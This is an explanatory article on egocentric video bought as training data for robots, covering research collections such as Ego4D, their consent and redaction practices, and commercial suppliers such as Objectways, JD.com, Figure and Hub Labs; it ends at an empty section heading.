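# Paid first-person video as training data for robots

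## What is egocentric video, and why do robot makers pay for it?

Egocentric video, also called first-person video, comes from a camera worn on the head or body and shows roughly what the wearer sees. Computer vision researchers have worked with it since the early 2010s. In 2025 and 2026 it also became a commercial product. Companies now pay people to wear cameras while they cook, clean, sew or repair things, and supply the recordings to firms that train robots.

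A recording session takes little equipment. In May 2026 Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, in southern India, filmed herself slicing mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head. An app sends her recordings to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States. If she films badly, the app "blares 'hands not detected'", she says in *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn. She earns 250 rupees an hour, just over two dollars. Objectways' clients order recordings of particular chores, such as folding clothes or making coffee. Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, describes a similar routine at Micro1, a Californian company that gives each recruit headgear, filming instructions and a list of tasks.

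The app checks for hands because the buyer mostly wants to see hands. For *HubEgo-100K*, a public collection of 10,124 hours of skilled work, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to mark which hands were visible in one frame per second. They threw out recordings in which the hands were mostly out of frame and cut every long stretch without hands from the rest.

The buyers work on embodied AI, AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot. They hope to improve the robot's policy, the model that turns what the robot sees and is told into movements. Developers commonly pretrain a policy on large, broad datasets, then adapt it in post-training with data from the target robot or task. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining gains from coverage, meaning exposure to many scenes, objects and ways of handling them,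 whereas post-training needs examples whose camera views and movements match the robot's own. Egocentric video is mainly a candidate for pretraining.

### From lifelogs to training data

People wore cameras long before anyone thought of using them to train robots. In the 1970s, the inventor Steve Mann built a device that worked as both a camera and a display for the eye, and from 1994 he publicly transmitted his life around the clock. Continuously recording a person's daily life with wearable cameras or sensors became known as lifelogging. Microsoft's SenseCam, a camera worn on a cord around the neck, took a still photograph whenever its sensors detected a change in light, temperature or movement, and could take 2,000 or more a day. It was used mainly in medicine, where patients with memory loss looked through the day's images and remembered events they had otherwise forgotten.

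In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited bids for LifeLog, a system that would collect a person's purchases, phone calls, emails, location and bodily signals and use them to infer the person's plans and preferences. DARPA cancelled the project in February 2004 after critics objected on privacy grounds.

Mann and the SenseCam patients kept records for their own use, and LifeLog would have kept them for the government's. A contributor, the person who wears the camera and records for a robot company, usually has no use for the recording and hands it over for money. A lifelog documents its wearer's life, but a robot developer needs to see the mango, the knife and the fingers. Old lifelogs would be poor training data because they lose the movement between pictures. Cameras like the SenseCam took at most about two pictures a minute, while the footage in HubEgo-100K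 runs at 30 frames a second.

### The missing store of robot movements

Developers of language models could train them on text that was already on the internet. Nothing comparable exists for robots, because a robot has to learn from images paired with motor commands, and people going about their lives produce no motor commands. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data.

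Goldberg says that, at current rates, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized store of data is 100,000 years away. This forecast should not be taken too literally, because every additional robot raises the rate and nobody has established that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. He recommends putting robots to useful work and saving what they record, as Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does. Its machines have accumulated 22 years of data, far more than the one-year set, but all of it concerns handling parcels. Robots need more variety in their data as well as more hours. Amirian and colleagues cite experiments in which policies coped better with new situations as the number of training environments and objects grew, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping.

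Working robots cannot yet supply that variety, so developers turn to four other sources. Two surveys, *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) and *Physical AI* (2026), compare these sources by how close their data is to actions a robot could execute.

| Source | What it records | Where the actions come from | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images, joint positions, gripper state | The commands sent to the robot | Variety of places and tasks |
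| Hand-held gripper | Images from the gripper's camera, the gripper's path | The path, converted for a given robot | Commands for the robot's joints |
| Egocentric video | Images of hands and objects, sometimes motion-sensor readings | Estimates of how the hands moved | Joint states, gripper signals, touch, any sign of how a robot would fare |
| Simulation | Computed images and exact object positions | The simulated robot | Faithful contact and friction |

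Teleoperation means collecting robot data by having a person steer the robot through a task. Goldberg likens it to puppetry, except that the robot logs the position of every motor along with the video. The data fit the robot more exactly than data from any other source, but they are also the slowest to gather. Fifty people spent 12 months on DROID, a well-known public set of robot demonstrations, and collected 350 hours, an average of seven hours each. Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about $20,000, excluding the operator's pay, according to Ma and colleagues. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, notes that output is limited to the number of robots times the hours they run. It adds that the operator never touches the object, so the data miss much of how people use contact, for instance when they feel for a grip.

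A hand-held gripper lets people record demonstrations with a robot's "hand" but without the robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) introduced the best-known version, a portable gripper fitted with a camera, which people used to wash a dish, fold a sweater and toss objects. The method has spread quickly. *PDRVLA* (2026) pooled six collections made this way and had about 10,259 hours left after filtering. Still, *EgoLive* (2026) points out that such devices usually suit particular robots and transfer poorly to others. They also interfere with ordinary work. A tailor cannot sew a shirt with a gripper in each hand, so this method produces staged demonstrations and very little footage of ordinary labour.

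Simulation needs neither a robot nor a person. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) estimates that a single graphics card generates 500 practice episodes of a task in about three hours. In the paper's timings across four tasks, simulation and people using their own hands each produced demonstrations roughly five times as fast as teleoperation. Simulation has worked well for robots that walk or fly, but it is much less reliable for handling objects. Goldberg's explanation is that grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that no one can measure well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

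To record egocentric video, a person simply does the task. *EgoMimic* (Kareer, Patel and colleagues, 2024) provides an early and much-repeated measure of the time this saves, comparing human demonstrations with teleoperation on the same three tasks. The easiest to speed up was putting a small toy in a bowl and tipping it out again, which gave 1,400 demonstrations in an hour by hand and 135 with the robot. The paper's totals for packing groceries work out at 120 an hour by hand against 60 with the robot, because someone had to reset the scene between attempts, and those for folding a shirt at about 350 against 86. The advantage ranged from twofold to tenfold, and the fivefold average from the 2026 timings falls inside that range. However, Kareer and colleagues wore research glasses with extra cameras that tracked the hands in three dimensions. A phone on the forehead does not do this, so software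 has to estimate the hand positions afterwards.

That estimate is the weak point of the approach. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains that most such video contains no actions that a robot could execute, and that mistakes in reconstructing the hands can carry over into what the robot learns. Ma and colleagues therefore propose using human video for most of the pretraining and a small amount of teleoperation to correct the mismatch between human and robot bodies. They report that, hour for hour, pretraining on egocentric video worked better than pretraining on robot data.

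Egocentric video is available in much larger quantities than robot data. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours on a generous count, while a single egocentric release, recorded by factory workers, contains 100,405 hours. Micro1 told Yang that it receives more than 160,000 hours of footage every month from about 4,000 people. Buyers of this footage pay for a camera and someone's time, but don't have to buy or repair a robot.

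### Why free video has not replaced paid video

Companies pay for first-person video even though the internet is full of videos of people chopping onions and fixing bicycles. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, according to Goldberg. He objects to using it because a flat image does not show exactly how far away things are, so software can track a hand only approximately, and approximate data are unreliable for training. He may well be right, but Sriramyachandra's phone also records flat images, so depth alone cannot explain why a company would pay for video of her kitchen and ignore a cooking channel's.

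A better explanation is how people film for an audience. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ZEGO*, searched public video platforms for usable first-person clips and describe the obstacles. A typical tutorial switches between the work, a presenter talking to the camera, and cutaway shots. Many videos show the worker from across the room. When hands appear, they are often gesturing or holding up a product, and during real work a tool may hide them for seconds at a time.

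Pan and colleagues estimate that about 0.54% of the video their searches found survives filtering. They used about 900,000 search phrases in many languages to find some 230 million candidate videos, then rejected around 96% of them based on a handful of preview images. Software split the remaining two million hours at every cut, discarded shots of ten seconds or less, tracked the hands at one frame per second and trimmed passages where the hands were idle. A vision-language model then removed video games, driving and remaining side views. This still left enough for a release of 39,400 hours, more than ten times the length of Ego4D, the best-known research collection.

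So web video is usable, but it is not quite the same product. Half the ZEGO clips last 19 seconds or less, whereas the median episode in HubEgo-100K lasts 4.9 minutes, so a ZEGO clip will rarely show all of a procedure with many steps. Some of the clips are only loosely egocentric, because Pan and colleagues also accept cameras mounted close to the worker's torso and pointing down at the hands. They provide hand positions in only two dimensions and have not yet tested the footage on a robot. Their release is for non-commercial research and contains timestamps and annotations that point to videos on other people's platforms, so a robot company gets neither the video files nor a commercial licence.

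Neither approach is obviously cheaper. Pan and colleagues calculate that processing the clips with the vision-language model costs about $2.36 per hour of their cleanest footage, close to what Sriramyachandra earns per hour of hers. But their figure excludes the cost of downloading and scanning two million hours of video, and her pay doesn't include what Objectways spends on checking and labelling her footage.

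Other groups collect video from the web on a larger scale. Ma and colleagues took the 5,000 hours of human video for their comparison from HumanNet, a million-hour collection that they list as curated from the web. Their result is good evidence that the first-person view and variety are useful. It is much weaker evidence for commissioning new recordings, because the footage that did so well already existed.

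Puneet Jindal, whose company Labellerr AI films factory workers in India, told Yang that human video was the obvious priority for the next three years. After that, he thought, software that converts ordinary YouTube videos to a first-person view might replace it.

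## How were Ego4D and other research collections made?

University researchers collected egocentric video mostly to teach computers to understand what a camera wearer sees and does. Facebook and 13 universities spent two years building Ego4D, the best-known of these collections. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in 74 locations and nine countries, or about four hours per person. The largest earlier egocentric collection had 100 hours, all from kitchens, and most earlier projects relied on graduate students to wear the cameras.

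Grauman and colleagues designed Ego4D with robots and augmented-reality glasses in mind. Both would have to cope with ordinary life, so the researchers started from a US government survey of how people spend their time. Each of the 14 teams looked for people whose days would together cover activities such as cleaning, gardening, shopping and talking with coworkers. Participants wore a camera for one to ten hours at a time and mostly did what they normally would.

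The paper describes most of the footage as unscripted. Nobody told these participants how to move their hands, but several teams influenced what they did. In Bristol, each person had to record at least two hours across four kinds of activity, with driving capped at 30 minutes. At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, people picked at least two activities from a list. Five sites asked participants to play games or socialise, because the researchers needed footage of groups. Since no camera battery lasts all day, people also tended to film the busier parts of the day.

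Labelling the video took far longer than recording it. Workers at two sites in Africa watched it in five-minute clips and wrote a sentence for each thing the camera wearer did, as if describing the scene to a friend on the phone. They wrote 3.85 million sentences. All the labelling took more than 250,000 hours, or about 68 hours for every hour of video.

### How the teams found their camera wearers

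The University of Catania in Italy first recruited relatives and friends of its students and staff, then found others by word of mouth. The 57 participants came from 24 occupations and kept the camera for days or weeks. One returned less than seven minutes of video and another nearly 16 hours.

Carnegie Mellon University wanted footage of skilled work, so in Pittsburgh it recruited carpenters, landscapers, mechanics and tree surgeons and excluded graduate students. Its campus in Kigali, Rwanda, filmed hobby craftspeople and daily workers, and tried to show tasks as Rwandans usually do them, such as washing clothes by hand.

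Facebook Reality Labs, the company's research arm for augmented and virtual reality, instead recorded its video on sets inside Facebook's buildings: four apartments, a clothes shop and a grocery. A vendor recruited 206 people from around Seattle, and in 2019 they performed everyday activities on these sets, such as cooking, lifting weights and paying fake bills. The resulting 400 hours make up 11% of Ego4D, and none were filmed in a real home. They are also the part of Ego4D most similar to the later commercial arrangement, in which a company pays strangers to perform chores from a list.

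The largest contribution came from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India. Its staff could not travel during the pandemic, so they shipped cameras to local coordinators in five states. The coordinators found people who made bricks, knitted or cut hair, and sent back the recordings and consent forms.

| Site | Camera wearers | People | Hours | Payment, according to the paper |
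|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | People found by local coordinators | 138 | 660.5 | Not stated |
| Pittsburgh | Mainly skilled tradespeople | 49 | Over 500 | Not stated |
| Facebook Reality Labs | People found by a vendor | 206 | 400 | Paid, no amount |
| Catania | Relatives, friends, acquaintances | 57 | 359 | Not stated |
| Universidad de los Andes, Colombia | University members, their families and friends | 77 | 302.5 | "Volunteer" participants |
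| Bristol | People reached by adverts and word of mouth | 82 | 262 | Reimbursed, no amount |
| Kigali | Craftspeople and daily workers | 14 | Over 150, partly released | Not stated |
| Tokyo | People from a temporary employment agency | 81 | 141 | Not stated |

The site descriptions in the paper's appendix give no payment amounts, even for the sites that the table leaves out. The Tokyo participants were recruited through a temporary employment agency, which suggests that they earned wages, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Bristol's participants were "reimbursed for their participation", which could mean a fee or only expenses. Readers therefore can't work out from the paper what Ego4D paid participants per hour, although Grauman and colleagues account in detail for the labour of the people who checked the footage afterwards.

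### Consent, review and redaction

Each partner wrote its own privacy policy within the consortium's shared rules. Partners had to follow their institution's research policy, with review by an independent ethics committee "where relevant". Camera wearers had to give informed consent. They could ask questions and withdraw at any time, and could review their video and redact parts of it. Everyone filmed in a private space also had to consent. In public places, the partners were to blur faces and other identifying details instead.

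Ego4D's site descriptions mention ethics boards or applications at eight institutions. The descriptions for Catania, Singapore, Universidad de los Andes and Facebook Reality Labs don't, possibly just because they are short.

Indiana University's procedure shows how the rules worked in practice. Researchers first met participants online, explained the cameras and agreed on an activity. They asked people to choose a spot at home where no identifying documents were visible and to avoid saying surnames. On the day of recording, they fitted the cameras, left, and came back about an hour later. Within a few days, each participant received a copy of the video and could ask the researchers to blur or cut anything in the picture or sound.

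This gave camera wearers real control before release. Withdrawing after release is harder, because other laboratories may already have copies on their own machines.

Bystanders, meaning people filmed who were not wearing the camera, had weaker protection in at least one place. The University of Minnesota's ethics board let the team assume consent from people who happened to be filmed in shops, in parks or at concerts, reasoning that the camera recorded only behaviour anyone could observe. Researchers still watched every second of the video to remove number plates, phone screens and credit cards, but did not have to blur passers-by.

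### Removing identifying details

The teams first set aside the video in which everyone had agreed to be identifiable. Faces remain unblurred in these videos, which make up 612 hours of Ego4D and include all 400 hours from Facebook Reality Labs. Staff then screened the rest by hand. A recording of one person knitting alone at home might contain nothing identifying and need no further work, but others showed an address on an envelope, the wearer's face in a mirror, or people in the street.

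Commercial software detected faces and number plates in the marked videos. Reviewers deleted its false alarms and added any it had missed. They also had to find names, passwords, phone screens and tattoos themselves and blur them frame by frame. An hour of outdoor footage could take ten hours to clean.

Carnegie Mellon kept a tally of the labour for 500 hours of video:

| Step | Video handled (hours) | Labour (hours) |
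|---|---|---|
| Scan everything and mark videos with faces, plates, cards and the like | 500 | 250 |
| Reject the software's false alarms | 115 | 115 |
| Search the same videos for missed details | 115 | 115 |
| Draw boxes around the missed details | 35 | 50 |
| Check everything a last time | 500 | 250 |
| **Total** | | **780** |

Nearly two-thirds of the labour was spent watching the whole collection twice at double speed. The 35 hours in the fourth row are almost a third of the footage that went through the software, so relying on the software alone would be risky. At Carnegie Mellon's rate, the 160,000 hours of video that Micro1 reports receiving every month would need about 250,000 hours of checking, or more than 1,400 people working full time. Detection software has probably improved since 2021, but someone would still have to decide which videos to trust it with.

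### What later collections changed

Many of the same researchers later built *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) and avoided most of this work by choosing where to film. They recorded 740 people in 13 cities practising eight kinds of skilled activity: cooking, bicycle repair, health procedures, music, dance, football, basketball and climbing. They could close off most of the locations to passers-by and get consent from everyone in view, so nearly all the video is available without blurring. They also controlled smaller risks in advance, for example by requiring participants who demonstrated a COVID test to throw it away before the result appeared.

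Each participant wore Meta's Aria research glasses, which weigh 75 grams and carry a colour camera, two side cameras that help locate the head and hands, eye trackers, microphones and motion sensors. Four or five more cameras, most of them on tripods, filmed the same person from outside. The researchers wanted both views because people learn a skill by watching someone else's body and then translating what they see into their own movements. They also recruited 52 coaches and teachers to comment on the performances and point out faults that a layperson would miss.

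The often-quoted total of 1,286 hours for Ego-Exo4D includes footage from every camera. *IndEgo* (2025) lists the first-person part as 221 hours, a small fraction of Ego4D's total. Takes last 2.6 minutes on average, and participants performed set tasks, such as replacing an inner tube or making an omelette, often at a professional level.

Ego-Exo4D also gives more detail about pay. Indiana University paid participants in gift cards, at $20 per hour of recording with a minimum of $20. It added $20 for travel to its facilities and another $20 for people who brought their own ingredients or bicycle supplies. Participants could look at their video and have it destroyed without losing the payment, though none did. This is a valuable protection, because people who would lose the money by withdrawing have a reason to stay in. The hourly rate was almost ten times what Sriramyachandra earns in Chennai,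 but wages in general are much higher in Indiana.

Every Ego-Exo4D participant at the institute in Hyderabad received compensation, again of an unstated amount. The institute's ethics board had required that people agree to take part without "any immediate financial incentives from the videos". These are consistent if participants were compensated for their time but had no share in anything the videos might earn, though Grauman and colleagues do not say so.

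#### A week in one house

*EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead made long recordings of a few people. Six volunteers lived together for seven days and wore Aria glasses for about eight hours a day. Fifteen fixed cameras and two radar devices covered the house. The group shopped, cooked, rehearsed music and dances, and prepared an Earth Day party. The dataset keeps 266 of the roughly 300 hours recorded, or about 44 hours per person.

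This collection is the closest to lifelogging of those described here, and its purpose is similar to that of the doctors who gave SenseCams to patients with memory loss. Yang and colleagues want to build an assistant that can answer questions such as where the scissors are and who used them last. They wrote 3,000 test questions, about two-thirds of which require the assistant to look back more than two hours.

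However, the researchers influenced what the six volunteers did that week. They set the party as a task, watched the volunteers, and gently encouraged them to do something more meaningful when they spent too long lying down with TikTok. The researchers wanted to keep idle time to a minimum, though it must fill a good part of any real lifelog. Every three hours, staff collected the glasses and spent about an hour copying the data. The volunteers had to stay in their rooms and do little during that hour, so that nothing important would go unrecorded.

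#### Industrial work, mistakes included

IndEgo, a project led from the Fraunhofer IPK institute in Berlin, covers industrial work. Twenty people recorded 197 hours of assembly, repair, woodworking and moving goods at an industrial research facility. Sometimes they received only a goal, such as dismantling a frame, and explained their reasoning as they worked. At other times they followed step-by-step instructions or worked in pairs, with both partners wearing camera glasses. The project told the technicians and other researchers who shared the space about the recording, and it obtained written consent from those who appeared in the background, a stricter rule than the one in Minnesota.

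The participants also labelled their own recordings, and a second person checked the labels. To test how consistent such labels are, up to three people annotated the same three hours of video. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.97 for the main steps of a procedure but only 0.25 for individual actions, or 0.54 after the researchers merged words with similar meanings. One person wrote "pick up device" and then "rotate device" where another wrote "flip device". *IndEgo* treats these differences as legitimate interpretations. They also add noise for anyone training a robot to follow written instructions, and more careful labelling will not entirely remove it.

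Participants repeated some tasks with deliberate mistakes, because an assistant for workers has to recognise when a job is going wrong.

#### Footage made for robots

EgoVerse's organisers, a group of universities and companies, take the opposite view of mistakes. They collect video specifically to train robots, and they tell the people recording to be decisive and to avoid hesitation and corrective movements. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) explains that they want movements with a clear intention, beginning and end. Contributors must also keep their hands in view whenever they can and perform each part of a task consistently. Staff then keep only the passages with frequent handling of objects.

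The collection has 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 people, an average of about 39 minutes per person, compared with four hours per person in Ego4D. Its nearly 80,000 episodes last about a minute on average. University laboratories supplied only 75 hours. They used Aria glasses and recorded six tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or placing a cup on a saucer, on a work surface of roughly 40 by 60 centimetres. Two industry partners supplied the other 94.5% of the hours, covering nearly 2,000 tasks. The paper calls them partner A and partner B, and credits Meta Reality Labs Research, Mecka AI and Scale AI with contributing data and engineering help.

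So a collection with mostly academic authors now consists almost entirely of company footage. Ego4D's appendix describes recruitment site by site. EgoVerse's appendix has twelve sections, on subjects from camera hardware to the database, but none covers recruitment, consent or pay. The companies may have handled all three properly, but a researcher who downloads the footage has less information to judge that by.

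### Licences and the move to robot training

Ego4D is available only to people who sign a licence that lists the permitted uses. Grauman and colleagues present this as a safeguard against harmful applications, though their paper describes the licence only in outline. Ego-Exo4D has a similar licence, which also sets out the consequences of breaking it. A licence binds the people who download the data, but it cannot widen what participants agreed to. Simon Fraser University's participants in Ego-Exo4D, for instance, consented to distribution "for research purposes". A company that wanted to train a commercial robot on their footage would have to consider that wording as well as the licence.

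Robotics was among the intended uses from the start. In one of Ego4D's tests, software had to predict where the camera wearer's hands would be a few moments later, which is close to the problem a robot's policy solves when it chooses its next movement. The first attempts did poorly because the wearer's head kept moving. A still hand appears to shift when the camera turns, and software working only from the picture can confuse head movement with hand movement.

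To separate the two movements, developers need to know how the head moved and where the hands were in three dimensions. Ego4D has motion-sensor readings for only 836 of its 3,670 hours. Punamiya and colleagues say that it and similar collections lack precise hand positions, include tasks that robots cannot yet do, and show activity too loosely organised to turn easily into demonstrations. Camera angle is also a problem in some of the footage. The eye-level glasses that Facebook Reality Labs used miss whatever happens close to the body, while a GoPro pointing down from the forehead shows the hands in detail.

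Developers have still used Ego4D clips for robot training, since a model can learn to recognise objects and actions without knowing the exact path of a hand. Robotics researchers also used equipment from perception research. Kareer and colleagues wore Aria glasses for EgoMimic, and EgoVerse's laboratories adopted the same device. For every frame, EgoVerse records the head's position and direction, along with 21 points on each hand.

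People without laboratory equipment can now contribute to EgoVerse, because it accepts video from an iPhone on a head strap as well as from the glasses. It estimates the same measurements from the iPhone video afterwards on remote computers. In 2021 Grauman and colleagues worried that Ego4D "could inspire future collection efforts without the same level of care". They promised to publish recommendations on good practice, but later collectors don't have to follow them.

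## How does the commercial market turn daily work into training data?

*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, tells the story of a seamstress in a Chinese garment factory, under the pseudonym Zhang Li. During 2026 the factory gave its workers a headlamp-like device with a small camera at the front and offered them a bonus for every hour they wore it. Soon nearly everyone wore one, and many did not much care where the video went.

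Video like Zhang's usually reaches a robot maker through several companies. Manufacturers build the head cameras. Data vendors take orders for footage, find places to film and people to do the filming, then clean and label the recordings. Robot makers and AI developers buy the result. Smaller firms often work between the vendor and the factory, handing out cameras and hiring through labour agencies or online platforms. According to 易, an order can pass through several subcontractors before it reaches the person wearing the camera. With so many firms involved, a robot maker may know little about how the people in its videos were recruited. Zhang doesn't know which company trains on her videos.

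A manager at a data company told 易 that the business is easy to enter and hard to defend because it consists mostly of organising people. Whoever can get into more workplaces at a lower cost has the advantage. Carson Lin, a data supplier in the manufacturing city of Dongguan, told Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, that some factory owners worry the cameras will slow their workers down. To persuade them, Lin pays the factories for the data and tells the owners that trained robots will one day work there.

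易 estimates that Chinese vendors charge about 100 to 300 yuan ($15 to $44) for an hour of data gathered without a robot, and 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of teleoperation. The price has to cover the contributor's pay, cameras, managers, data transfer, labelling and inspection. It also depends on what the customer orders. Some customers want plain video in bulk for pretraining, while others want the exact path of each hand, which takes much more processing.

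### Four ways to collect footage

Collecting video at home through a phone app needs the least organisation. Objectways collects it this way from Sriramyachandra in Chennai, who supplies the kitchen and the labour. Each new contributor gives the buyer footage of an unfamiliar home, but the novelty soon fades. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in China's Shandong province, films her chores for six hours a day. She told Rest of World that her apartment is now spotless because she cleans it so often. Her later videos must therefore show her cleaning an already clean apartment, which is of limited use for training a robot to deal with dirt.

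During a factory shift, people record work they would have done anyway. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear body cameras and that AI companies buy the footage. The best-documented collections of this kind come from Build AI, which released Egocentric-10K, with 10,000 hours of factory video, and then Egocentric-100K, a collection of manual labour video about ten times as large. Both are free and licensed for commercial use.

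Build AI doesn't publish the number of workers, but Amirian and colleagues quote its averages of 4.68 hours per worker in the smaller release and 7.06 in the larger, which imply about 2,100 and 14,200 workers. Frames in the larger release measure only 456 by 256 pixels, about an eighteenth of the pixels in a frame of Egocentric-10K, so small parts and fingertips will often be hard to make out.

Other companies film in staged homes and studios, as Facebook Reality Labs did for Ego4D. According to the blogger faustotounsi in *AI Robots*, Cogito Tech turns offices, rented apartments, restaurants and grocery shops in India into studios where workers wear head cameras. On a set, a company can control the lighting, keep passers-by out and film the same task as often as it likes, but always in the same few rooms.

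Finally, some companies employ data collectors directly. Tesla has dozens of workers who act out movements for its humanoid robot Optimus, according to another blogger, jeffxiong, in *Data Hunger*. Shift, a New York startup, cleans people's homes for free if they let it film there, and its employees wear head cameras while they clean, faustotounsi writes. This gives Shift both real homes and trained camera wearers, but it has to pay for the cleaning. The evidence for Cogito Tech, Tesla and Shift comes from personal blogs and is weaker than the evidence for the app and factory collections.

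JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, is combining several of these methods. In April 2026 it announced that it would gather 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years. It plans for up to 600,000 people to take part, 100,000 of them its own employees. JD.com has designed its own head camera and plans to use it in warehouses, shops and homes. In Suqian, its founder's home town, it works with the local government, and residents of a "data collection neighborhood" earn money by filming their chores. It has also recruited workers at a centre for elderly people and on a kiwifruit farm.

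JD.com doesn't need 600,000 people to record 10 million hours. Divided evenly, that is less than 17 hours each, which Gao would record in three days. Fewer than 3,000 people could meet the hours target if they kept up her pace for 300 days a year. JD.com may want 600,000 people for the variety of their homes and jobs, or it may have announced the largest number it thought it might reach.

Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker Agibot, rents recording devices to the public. Contributors rent a device for at least a week, pick tasks from a platform called Mifeng Pai, and earn money only for footage that passes Mifeng's check. The company reported 20,000 registered users and 13,000 submitted tasks in its one-month trial, according to the *Beijing News* article *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026). At least 7,000 of those users therefore submitted nothing, so registrations are a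 poor guide to how much video a platform will get.

### Why Figure built its own supply

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, started as a customer of the data vendors. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company tried to buy footage for Helix, the AI system that runs its robots, but no vendor could deliver enough of it with the variety and quality Helix needed. Figure then built its own app, ran it for four months without publicity, and launched it as Index in August 2026. Contributors film themselves at home or at work. Customers can also use the app to book a contributor, who comes to their home or business and films while helping with chores.

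At the launch, Figure reported 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and more than 44,000 weekly users, to whom it had paid $15 million in total. They had uploaded over 16 million videos, and were adding 30 minutes of video every second. That is 43,200 hours a day, nearly twelve times the length of Ego4D. Variety grew more slowly than hours. Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours, so it averaged more than eight hours of video per environment.

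At a company meeting in October, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported 37.5 million videos, 112 countries, 210,000 weekly uploaders and 81 minutes of video per second (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). Most of the growth came from new contributors. If the August and October upload rates held around the clock, the average contributor uploaded about seven hours of video a week in August but only about four in October. Koetsier calls the 81 minutes "training data", but the number probably measures uploads, as Figure's earlier rate did.

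Koetsier writes that Figure now takes in more of its own data than it gets from 51 external producers combined, which suggests that it still uses some outside data.

Before training Helix on an upload, Figure puts it through five stages:

1. **Filtering.** Software checks for technical faults, a poor picture and content that is no use for the purpose.
2. **Fraud review.** Analysts look at samples of each user's videos for deliberate attempts to get past the filters.
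3. **Deduplication.** Software turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos, and discards segments too close to anything Figure has already accepted.
4. **Rebalancing.** Figure sets quotas for tasks, taking into account how well each video matches the task its contributor selected. It also groups the embeddings into clusters, which pick up differences that the task names miss.
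5. **Annotation.** Each remaining episode gets written captions at several levels of detail.

Deduplication probably affects regular contributors most. Figure compares each new segment with everything it has already accepted, so it is likely to keep less and less from someone who films the same kitchen every morning. The company does not disclose its similarity threshold or the share of uploads that pass all five stages. The 37.5 million videos are therefore an upper limit on the training set, which could be much smaller.

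Mifeng's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, told 张 that the market is flooded with footage of people folding clothes, and that customers now ask for videos of specialised skills such as plumbing, car repair, hairdressing and manicures.

### From a watchmaker's bench to a dataset

Hub Labs, the San Francisco company behind HubEgo-100K, collects video of this kind of skilled work and publishes its methods in more detail than Figure does. Amirian and colleagues divide the process into nine stages and show the result for a watchmaker assembling a watch movement.

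The watchmaker first records a named task, without a script, using a phone worn on the head. Hub Labs' app saves high-definition video at 30 or 60 frames a second and readings from the phone's motion sensors, usually about 100 per second. Software then uses the motion readings and the video to check that the phone was on someone's head, and removes the footage if it wasn't.

A vision-language model then divides the recording into segments and keeps those that show the hands doing the named task. The watchmaker's finished episode is 14.8 minutes long, and the model classified 99.7% of it as on task.

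The fourth stage checks for hands. Two models label one frame per second, and a frame counts as showing a hand if either model finds one. Frames they label unclear count as empty. In the watchmaker's episode, all but about two of the roughly 888 sampled frames show a hand, and 90.3% show both. Hub Labs also requires a minimum share of frames with both hands, but doesn't publish the number. Such a rule favours work at a bench. Even among the episodes that passed, both hands appear in only 52.2% of frames for sweeping and vacuuming, against 91% for peeling and shelling.

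In the privacy stage, models inspect one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents, screens and number plates. The rules depend on what they find:

| What the models flag | What Hub Labs does |
|---|---|
| A child, in even one frame | Cuts the passage, with a five-second margin |
| A face or private text, in two or more frames in a row | Cuts the passage, with a five-second margin |
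| A face or private text, in a single frame | Withholds the whole segment |

These rules are strict once a model has flagged something, but the software inspects only some frames and can miss someone who crosses the picture between them. Ego4D's staff screened their footage by hand. Hub Labs automates every stage from the head check to the timing checks, but if a human reviewer has made a decision, it overrides the software's.

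The sixth stage turns the remaining segments into episodes. Hub Labs splits any segment longer than 30 minutes into equal parts and converts 60-frame-a-second video to 30. Next, software checks the timing, lines up the motion readings with the pictures, and counts every gap between frames that is more than one and a half times the normal length. About 5.5% of the released episodes contain at least one such gap, and the catalogue marks them so that users can leave them out.

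Even a faultless recording can be excluded at the eighth stage, when Hub Labs rebalances the hours across 56 types of task. Amirian and colleagues give no quotas, but the totals suggest that Hub Labs used them. Eleven task types ended up with between 317 and 323 hours each, and another 14 with between 68 and 70. Hub Labs presumably had more footage of at least some of these tasks and left it out.

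In the last stage, another model describes each episode. It labelled the watchmaker's episode "Assemble and lubricate watch movement components", rated the work hard, and wrote a longer instruction listing the tweezers, oiler and screwdriver. No human has audited these labels. Hub Labs then packages the video with its sensor readings and annotations in a format that robotics researchers commonly use.

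The 41,688 recordings in the release yielded 72,754 episodes. Amirian and colleagues do not say how many hours of video they started with, so the rejection rate is unknown. They cite a project that applied two similar checks to Ego4D footage. In that project, 48% of the footage was steady enough, and 25% was both steady enough and showed the person's hands. Contributors who know that a company wants to see their hands should do better than Ego4D's did.

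### Sorting the footage on the phone

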